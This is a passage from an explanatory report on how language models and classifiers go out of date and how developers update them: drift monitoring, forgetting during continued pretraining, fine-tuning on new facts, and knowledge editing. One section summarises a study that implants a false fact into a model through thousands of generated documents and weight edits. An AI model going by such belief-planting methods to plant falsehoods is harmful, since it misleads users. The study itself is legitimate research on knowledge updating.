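Now suppose "turnip" goes from 0.1% of comments to 0.5%, spread evenly across the site. The index for the three sections doesn't change, and an index that sorts comments just by whether they contain the word is only 0.006. But if every use is now an insult and the filter lets them all through, it misses 50 abusive comments on a day with 10,000 comments, or one in six if 300 of that day's comments are abusive. Tracking the filter's scores wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the filter gives these comments the same low scores as before.

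Counting individual words works better here, since a jump from 10 uses a day to 50 is easy to spot. But most words that suddenly become popular are names in the news, so someone has to read a few of the comments containing a word to find out what it now means.

### Fresh labels and tests ordered by date

Developers need new right answers to confirm that the old ones no longer hold, and the new answers often arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a five-year loan. Readers of the news site report some comments within minutes, but they can't report comments that the filter has hidden.

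The site could instead draw 500 random comments a week, including hidden ones, and have people label them under the current guidelines. If the filter's true error rate is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall within 1.9 percentage points of it. A sample this size is enough to detect a broad decline, but it would contain only two or three comments with the word "turnip", and misclassifying all of them would add only about half a point to the error rate. To check a suspect word, the developers need a separate sample of comments that contain it.

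A developer can also include some previously labelled comments from 2024 in each batch. If labellers give these the same labels as before while the filter's errors on new comments increase, the comments people post have probably changed. If labellers now judge the old comments differently, either the right answers have changed or the site has hired stricter labellers. Having a few of the original labellers take part helps to distinguish these explanations.

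Tests ordered by date can also show how often a filter needs updating. The developers could train one version on comments up to the end of 2022, measure its error rate in each month of 2023 and 2024, and repeat this with later end dates. If the error rate typically rises by two percentage points in nine months, they have a rough schedule for updates, but they can't predict sudden changes this way.

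### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers of language models often publish a knowledge cutoff, which can fall well before the model's release. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) puts the cutoff of all eight models it tested in 2023. One of them, Mistral 24B, came out on 30 January 2025, when its newest training data were already more than a year old.

A model's knowledge of a particular subject can become sparse long before its stated cutoff date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well open models predicted the text of each version. Three models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes a March 2020 copy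 of Wikipedia, best predicted the versions from that month. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy from March 2023 but best predicted versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to two causes. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that developers use to remove duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the latest one.

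These were early open models, and the method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which companies don't always release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that even a release date doesn't establish how recent the training data are for a model available only through a company's servers.

### Questions from the daily news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tracked the decline with Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions that language models wrote from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024. One question asked which streaming service would show a certain film by May 2024. A model may have learned the answer in training if the event happened before its cutoff, but it has to forecast later events.

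Between the start and the end of the period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Part of the first drop came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers. The two strongest models show the pattern on multiple-choice questions:

| | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
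| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored eight points lower for 2023 than for 2021, although both years were before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest that recent news was under-represented in the training data.

Dai and colleagues also let models consult five news articles per question, all published before the day the answer became known. Recent articles often helped, but old ones sometimes made Llama 3 8B less accurate than having none, and accuracy still declined over time. Most models' accuracy declined slightly even when they received the article containing the answer, although it was then around 90%. They conclude that retrieval can't fully replace further training, because the models' grasp of current language and events is itself outdated. The later questions may also have been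 somewhat harder, and the researchers switched to newer models for writing the questions in autumn 2024.

### Outdated medical answers

Medicine allows a clearer test, because official bodies publish dated revisions of their advice. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration's reviews of medical evidence had changed their verdict. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and in 2019 an update found that they may. The researchers asked eight models to choose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" for each question. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

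Random guessing among three verdicts would pick the outdated one 33% of the time, so that range is less alarming than it looks. The better evidence is that models did worse on questions from more recent years in the full set of 16,501. Older reviews also appeared more often than newer ones in the training data of OLMo 2, the only model whose data were fully open.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 questions about medical guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible ones that had never been in any version of the guideline, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and one of the invented ones 3%. Guessing can't easily explain why it chose the outdated recommendation so much more often than the invented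 ones. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff, so a developer can't assume that a model is up to date on everything before that date.

One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had retrieved the right guideline along with other documents that may have conflicted with it.

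Even when a model is given the updated text, it may not fully use it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that revised it. Across 1,709 revisions, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change 98.0% of the time, but only 77.9% of its answers fully incorporated it. An answer could fail this strict standard through a minor omission, and 91.6% of the answers were clinically correct. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%, so old knowledge was not its main problem.

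### Voting rules in chatbots

Public chatbots have given outdated answers about voting, even with web search switched on. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six leading models 15 questions that ordinary voters might ask in each of ten US states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. Of the 900 answers in English, 6% were outdated, another 6% were wrong in other ways and 16% were incomplete. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or otherwise wrong, compared with 12% in English. GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete, while 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's were outdated.

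Several of the worst questions concerned rules that had changed:

- Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to resolve a problem with their signature. Five of the six models gave the old deadline of five business days.
- In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a postal ballot. All six models stated the old rule in at least one language.
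- Minnesota has let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot since 2024. Models often said that the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

Each of these is concept drift, and a monitor that tracked only the wording of voters' questions would not have detected it. De la Fuente and colleagues think Arizona's current deadline may be hard to find online. In other cases the models may not have searched. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search can fail to detect that a question depends on the date.

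The error rates probably overstate the problem nationwide, because the researchers chose some states for their recent changes. They also asked each question only once per language and accessed five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public chatbots have.

### When to update

Developers don't need statistics to detect an announced change. The site's operators know in advance when a new policy will take effect. The maker of a chatbot can keep a list of voting rules and medical guidelines, with a test question for each, and rerun the questions whenever a rule or guideline changes.

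The stability index and word counts are easy to compute and can help detect changes that nobody announces, but they are noisy. If the site sorts comments into 20 categories and looks at only 200 new comments, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.1. When these measures suggest a change, the developer should therefore have more comments labelled before retraining the filter.

Labelled samples produce false alarms too. Suppose the filter's true error rate is 4%, and the site raises an alarm whenever the filter is wrong on more than 5% of the 500 comments labelled that week. It will get five or six false alarms a year. Waiting for two bad weeks in a row reduces this to fewer than one a year, but also delays the response to a real problem. If the error rate jumps to 7% and the site receives 10,000 comments a day, each week of delay adds about 2,100 wrong decisions. Labelling another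 500 comments right after the first alarm avoids most of that delay, and costs far less than an unnecessary retraining, which might also introduce new errors.

Retraining a large language model for every new rule is too expensive, so developers may correct urgent facts separately, for example through retrieval. Some corrections also need an end date. Arizona's current deadline comes from a temporary law that covers elections only through 2026, so a chatbot updated with it now could be wrong again in 2027.

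## Can a language model learn new knowledge without losing the old?

A language model that has missed two years of news, laws and new words needs more than a few separate corrections. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider training a new model from scratch too expensive for frequent updates. Continued pretraining, which trains the existing model further on new text, is cheaper but can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities or knowledge.

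### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A language model uses the same weights to predict capital cities, computer code and recipes, so a change that improves one prediction can make another worse. The loss on the new text doesn't prevent this, because a fact that the text never mentions contributes nothing to the average loss, just as Swahili comments contributed nothing in the news site's data.

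*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny model that learned four tasks one after another: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

Keeping the weights close to their old values would protect performance on old tasks but also limit what the model can learn. The trade-off is worst in a model with little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter and then tried to improve its Spanish. Its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse. When the same kind of model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, its Spanish improved without its English getting worse.

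### Four defences

The most direct defence is replay, which mixes old text with the new:

total loss = loss on new text + λ × loss on old text

The number λ sets how much the old text counts. Developers who no longer have the old text can let the model write a substitute before the new training starts. In the experiment with four tasks, replaying this generated text eliminated the forgetting. Marek and colleagues got the best results by penalising changes in the model's predicted probabilities on the replayed text. When they taught Llama 3.2 1B a language for designing computer chips, this penalty almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of general knowledge, even when the replayed text came from another developer's pretraining data. Ordinary training on that text made the forgetting worse, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second new collection of text. *When to Review*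 (2026) proposes replaying each old passage on its own schedule, sooner if the model now predicts it badly.

Developers can also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Smaller steps cause less forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed. With replay, they could keep the rate high and the model still forgot little. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues, who raised the learning rate again at the start of the new training and mixed in a small share of old text. The recipe worked on models with up to 10 billion parameters.

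A third defence penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version elastic weight consolidation:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + sum over weights i of (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i after the old training, and F_i estimates how sharply the old loss rises when that weight moves. Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and the new task needs them to add up to 4. The old task depends heavily on the first weight (F = 9) and only slightly on the second (F = 1). Ordinary training moves both to 2, which raises the old loss by ½ × (9 × 1² + 1 × 1²) = 5. With a small λ, training with the penalty moves them to about 1.2 and 2.8, which still add up to 4 but raise the old loss by only ½ × (9 × 0.2² + 1 × 1.8²) = 1.8.

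Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. Their network learned each new scrambling and stayed accurate on the old ones. A penalty that protected all weights equally restricted the network too much for it to learn new tasks well. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title. They confirmed the benefit on small image tasks and found slightly slower learning.

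Weight penalties look less promising for facts in language models. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified one-layer model in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They found that weight penalties changed only how fast the model forgot, while replaying even a little old data changed where training ended up. Their experiments with larger models on invented biographies gave consistent results.

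Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the old weights and trains a small number of additional ones. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + B × A, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, about 1 million weights in total. Removing B and A restores the old model exactly, but while they are in place they can still distort what the model learned earlier. In one test by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less new mathematics than ordinary training and also forgot more.

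### Sixteen months of new web pages

Many studies of forgetting switch a model abruptly from one task to an unrelated one. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a routine update. They trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff. The pages ran from March 2024 to June 2025 for five of the models, and started in August 2024 for Gemma 3 1B, which has a later cutoff. The main collection contained 6 billion tokens.

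The researchers then used the Daily Oracle questions, drawn from each day's news, to test the models on events before and after their cutoffs. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't do well by always answering "yes".

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Change on later events | Change on earlier events |
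|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Scores rose by an average of 0.043 for later events and 0.027 for earlier ones. Öncel and colleagues count five of the six models as improving on earlier events, although the change for Llama 3.1 8B rounds to zero. Retraining two of the models shifted their results by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes may be noise. The researchers report each model's results at its best learning rate, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. But three Qwen3 models improved on both periods without this search and with an assumed cutoff.

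Average accuracy on 13 tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, but accuracy on some individual tests fell further. OLMo 2 7B, which gained most on the news questions, fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on a test of common sense and from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic, while its reading comprehension rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

### Newly right and newly wrong answers

A stable or rising score can also hide changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, OLMo 2 1B got 20.0% of the questions newly right and 12.3% newly wrong, a net gain of 7.7 points. Öncel and colleagues compared these two shares in 191 sets of results from different models and training settings, and fitted a line:

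share newly wrong = 0.60 × share newly right + 0.025

If 200 of 1,000 answers become right, the line predicts that 145 others become wrong, for a net gain of 55 right answers. If fewer than about 60 become right, it predicts a net loss. No setting combined large gains with almost no losses.

A model can get a question newly wrong without having forgotten a fact. OLMo 2 1B first answered 55% of these true-or-false questions correctly, barely better than guessing. A model that guessed at random both before and after the update would get 25% of the questions newly right and 25% newly wrong without learning or forgetting anything. The line therefore predicts how many answers an update will change better than it predicts how much knowledge the model will lose.

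### What did the models learn?

The gains on later events may not come mainly from learning new facts either. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the main training collection, and the models improved about as much on extra questions written from articles in that collection. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last training page. Five of the six models improved on these too, with an average gain of 0.028 across all six, although the events could not have appeared in the training text.

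The researchers conclude that the models gained up-to-date background knowledge and reasoning rather than memorising articles. Better use of the question format could also explain part of the gain. On true-or-false questions about later events, Gemma 3 1B's macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy by only 0.04, so much of the improvement in macro-F1 came from a better balance between "yes" and "no" answers.

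This could help explain why more text improved scores so little. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B scored the same with 40 billion tokens, chosen by a looser quality standard, as with the original 6 billion, while OLMo 2 1B's score rose only from 0.49 to 0.51. Training Gemma on the smaller collection seven times did not help either. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run. They conclude that quality matters more than quantity. That holds for these questions, but a developer who needs a model to know thousands of obscure new facts may still need the pages that state them.

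The best learning rate varied between models. Gemma did best on the news questions at 0.00003, which the paper recommends as a starting point, but its general scores were still rising at a learning rate ten times higher. OLMo 2 1B scored 0.45 before the update, 0.44 after an update at nearly the recommended rate, and 0.50 after one at 0.000001.

LoRA scored nearly as high as full training on later events. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 originally, 0.540 after full training and 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but not time.

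### Old pages in new crawls

Öncel and colleagues think earlier knowledge survived because the new text contained so much of the old. Only 30–40% of the addresses in each crawl were new. The rest were pages that crawlers had visited before, some unchanged, and the makers of the collection had removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. The models therefore got unplanned replay of old text. Cheng and colleagues had blamed the same old pages for leaving models with outdated knowledge, so these pages both slow updates and protect what the model already knows.

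The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on new pages alone. They argue that new pages cannot be strictly separated from old ones when developers keep their pretraining data secret. But OLMo 2's data are public, so at least an approximate test seems feasible.

Repeated updates did not cause serious forgetting. After Llama 3.2 3B was trained on three successive half-years of text, its score on events before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535. Its score on events in the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same score as after one combined update.

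A chatbot also needs post-training after such an update. After the same supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B averaged 48% accuracy on the news questions without continued pretraining and 53% with it. Direct preference optimization then raised this to 54%, but slightly lowered the updated Llama 3.1 8B's score. Such small changes in only two models aren't enough to show whether preference training tends to erase new knowledge.

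All of this evidence comes from English text and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and it is hard to extrapolate to the largest models. Most of the models that gained least had seen more text per parameter, which fits Marek and colleagues' finding about spare capacity, but with only six models the pattern is not statistically significant. Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forgot less than smaller ones that initially predicted text equally well. But Hou and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting during fine-tuning got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

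### False answers after fine-tuning on new facts

Developers might prefer to teach a finished model new facts through short questions and answers, but in 2024 this looked risky. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

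The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so it had learned few of them if training stopped early, and they did almost no harm. When training continued until the model had learned them all, it began to get other facts wrong. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on separate questions it had reliably answered before was 96% at the early stopping point and 56% at the end. Across the mixtures, the damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Gekhman and colleagues recommended stopping early or removing unknown facts, and concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

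One suspected cause was that such training teaches a model to answer questions whether or not it has learned the answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against two others: that the model runs out of capacity, and that new facts interfere with similar old ones. In the experiment, Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the countries of invented places. Some had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real place names, while others had random codes. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by at most 4 when they had codes. Names that were part word and part code produced intermediate losses.

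Interference explains the difference more easily than a lack of room or a general habit of guessing, since the model learned the new facts in every case. The model represents "Bergadena" much as it represents "Milan", so training it to place Bergadena in Greece also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a compatible finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The codes don't completely rule out guessing, since a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code.

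Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the damage by using self-distillation. They briefly trained the model on known facts and saved a copy. Then, while the model learned 8,000 unknown facts, they penalised it for departing from the copy's predicted probabilities.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 96% |
| Known and unknown facts | 95% | 78% |
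| The same, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | 91% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |

Elastic weight consolidation and LoRA left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%. The approach in the last row suits developers who want to teach a format without teaching facts. Self-distillation also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, cutting the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the responses worse.

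The warning from 2024 therefore still applies to plain fine-tuning on isolated facts, but it isn't a general limit on learning. Öncel and colleagues attribute the protection of earlier knowledge in their experiments to old pages, while here the saved copy protected it. The self-distillation results also suggest that developers may be able to lose fewer than the 0.6 answers per answer gained that Öncel and colleagues measured without any penalty for forgetting.

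### The "sleep" method

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these defences in a method that alternates between taking in new text and processing it. During "sleep", the model receives little or no new text and trains mainly on text it has generated. The model's blocks of weights update at different speeds. Fast blocks pick up recent information, and slow blocks keep it for longer.

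The first stage, memory consolidation, happens just before a fast block is due to change and might lose what it holds. The software calculates the change but does not apply it yet. It adds a small pair of matrices, like those in LoRA, to the next slower block and trains only these, so that the model with both the change and the new matrices gives the same outputs as the old one. The training uses text generated by both versions and rewards the new version for continuing the old version's text in a similar way. After this training, the software applies the change and clears the fast block's own added matrices for reuse.

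In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice texts about new material. The software selects the most promising ones plus a few at random, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. The model is rewarded for a text if the copy trained on it then does better on a test, so it learns to write more useful practice texts. This builds on an earlier method called SEAL.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method by training a model on 200 passages and asking 974 questions about them without showing the passages again:

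| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 46.2% |

Most of the gain came from the practice texts. With 974 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lead over SEAL is modest. The test measured how well the model learned the passages but didn't measure what it forgot.

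The evidence about forgetting comes only from tests of the first stage. Models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on examples in its prompt lost most of its ability, while one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. The method also beat elastic weight consolidation on three text-classification tasks with classes added over time, in models of about 3 and 8 billion parameters. These tests involved much less text than a year's worth of web pages, and each round of consolidation uses additional weights.

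### How developers refresh their models

Commercial developers publish little about how they update deployed models. Hou and colleagues note that developers revise these models in successive versions, and that each round of post-training can erode what earlier rounds established. OpenAI has described one defence, which was to mix pretraining text into the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to limit such losses. But outsiders can't tell from a later knowledge cutoff whether a developer continued training an old model or started again, or how much old text it replayed.

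## How can a single outdated fact be replaced?

Suppose a chatbot still tells Arizona voters that they have five business days to fix a problem with their signature, although the current rule is five calendar days. Its developers can correct this in three ways without waiting for the next broad update. They can train the model on text that states the new deadline. They can use knowledge editing, which means calculating a small change to the weights that replaces this one answer. Or they can leave the model unchanged and use retrieval, where software looks up the current rule and adds it to the prompt.

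All three can make the chatbot answer "five calendar days" when a voter asks for the deadline. But the correction may not carry over when another voter asks, "Do I have five business days?"

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared recall questions with recognition questions. They used 150 invented facts from areas such as medicine and politics, so that none could already be in a model's training data. They fine-tuned models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), each in two sizes, using only ten differently worded statements of each fact. One invented fact was that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. To test recall, they asked what cures the disease. To test recognition, they asked whether Hoibalbali cures it and whether some other substance does.

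In the first phase, as the models learned the facts, they could always recognize a fact before they could recall it. For a while, a model could reliably confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but could hardly ever name it. More training usually closed this gap, and did so faster in larger models. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't notice the gap.

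In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, and recall of the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts.

In the third phase, the update, the researchers put a new answer into every training sentence and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models now gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked about each answer directly, they confirmed both. A chatbot in this state would give the first voter the right deadline and tell the second voter that the old deadline is also right.

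Davidson and colleagues explain that the models were never given any text saying that the old answer was wrong. The effect may be partly reasonable for some of the facts, since a disease can have two cures, but it would be harder to justify for a legal deadline.

### Tests on frontier models

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had learned, so they used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to different degrees. The models did well at both recall and recognition on the best-covered facts and badly at both on the most obscure. On facts in between, they were better at recognition than recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

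The averages are weaker evidence of a gap. Across all three kinds of record, GPT 5.4 recalled 45% of the facts and answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. But a model that knew 45% of the facts and guessed on the rest would get 72.5% of those questions right. The same calculation predicts 82.5% for the largest Gemini 3 model, which scored 83%. For the basketball games, it predicts 75% for GPT 5.4, which scored well above that, at 84%, so the gap seems real there.

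More reasoning made GPT 5.4 accept more statements, both correct and false, but did not help it recall more. It accepted 90% of correct statements, up from 82%, and rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%.

To test whether models retain old answers, the researchers asked them whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. If the song had held that rank in a nearby week instead, the odds of a correct "no" were 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash than for a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues see this as a trace of the same double confirmation. However, songs from later weeks also caused errors, and for Gemini 3 Flash they did so about as often as songs from earlier weeks. Confusion between neighbouring weeks could therefore explain the result just as well.

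### Would explicit denials help?

Developers could add sentences saying that the old answer no longer holds. Davidson and colleagues did not test this, but it should help with direct questions because it supplies information missing from the training text. However, a model could also learn to say no to everything, so developers would have to check that it still confirms the new answer and other true statements. A denial also repeats the old answer alongside the subject, which could keep the two linked. It may be safer to write "Voters had five business days until the law changed", which corrects the rule and is still accurate about the past.

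Some evidence suggests that richer training text can displace an old answer more thoroughly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, one at a time, to test whether it would use them or merely repeat them. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers either stated the fact in the prompt, edited the model's weights with a method called AlphaEdit, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The generated documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers written as if the fact were true.

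The trained model applied the new temperature in indirect tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. It usually kept using that temperature even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against the new temperature for four turns. When the fact was only in the prompt, the model also used it in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The edited model did poorly even on the indirect tasks. This comparison may underrate editing, because the researchers had to break a detailed story into many single-sentence edits.

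Training was less reliable for absurd claims. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. A real update is true and usually plausible, so it should be easier to teach. Even so, 40,000 documents are a lot for one voting deadline. When training did not include the web pages and a special tag on the generated documents, the model also mentioned the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

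### Editing a layer

Most editing methods rely on the idea, described in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), that some layers of a language model work like a store of keys and values. When the model processes a question about the Arizona deadline, it computes a list of numbers called the key. The layer multiplies the key by its weight matrix W to produce another list, the value, which later layers turn into an answer.

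Developers first have to find which layer of the model to edit. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, causal tracing. It replaces the model's internal numbers at one layer with numbers from a different input and measures how much the answer changes. The layers where the replacement changes the answer most are the candidates for editing.

ROME, an influential method from 2022, then changes the matrix as follows:

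W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key for the fact, and C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. L is a list of numbers chosen so that W′k = v, where v is a value that leads to the new answer. This gives

L = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule that many methods share. The rule minimises the error on the new facts plus λ times the change in the values of other keys. For a single fact, the solution approaches ROME's formula as λ shrinks towards zero.

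Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show a side effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old value is Wk = (1, 0), so L = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The new matrix is

W′ = [ 0 0 ; 1 1 ]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and leaves (0, 1) alone. But it turns a nearby key, (0.8, 0.6), into (0, 1.4), although that key belongs to another fact whose value should have stayed at (0.8, 0.6). With C equal to the identity, each key's value changes by L times the key's overlap with k, which is 0.8 here.

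The matrix C can reduce this damage. If (0.8, 0.6) were very common in ordinary text, C would tilt the update so that the output for this key hardly changed, but the outputs for some rarer keys would change more. AlphaEdit goes further by restricting the update to directions at right angles to the protected keys.

Baser and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They edited facts with five methods and measured how much the models' predictions for other facts changed. The more similar a model's internal representations of two facts were, the more editing one tended to change predictions for the other, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. Facts that people see as unrelated can have similar representations, so an edit about politics may change an answer about music.

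### Edited models that answer freely

Editing methods have often scored close to 100% in published tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests with questions that the models had originally got wrong. Six methods succeeded an average of about 96% of the time in the older style of testing, but 38.5% of the time when Llama 2 7B wrote its own answers.

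The older tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens each time it predicted the next one, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, an error the older tests would not have detected. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 78% when its answers were cut to the correct length and 56% when the model stopped on its own.

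The low average partly reflects a few very weak methods. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, scored below 2% on these questions in all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, while the best method for each model scored 56% to 69%. Even with the best methods, a developer could not rely on an edit without checking it.

An edited model can also revert to the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president instead of Joe Biden. It completed "The President of the United States is" correctly, but returned to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. The paper attributes such reversals partly to later layers, which brought information about the old answer back into the prediction. ROME and similar methods do not change those layers.

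Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, reverted to the old answer in 73% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about that answer, and in 35% after a question like the one about Biden. Xie and colleagues had selected cases prone to this failure, so these figures do not measure how often edits fail this way in general.

Editing one fact also doesn't reliably update the facts that depend on it. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to say that Lyon is the capital of France. To be consistent, the model should stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. The researchers tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with linked questions about economics, physics, history and biology. Edits to broad concepts often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, and large numbers of edits could make the models contradict themselves.

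### Many edits and later training

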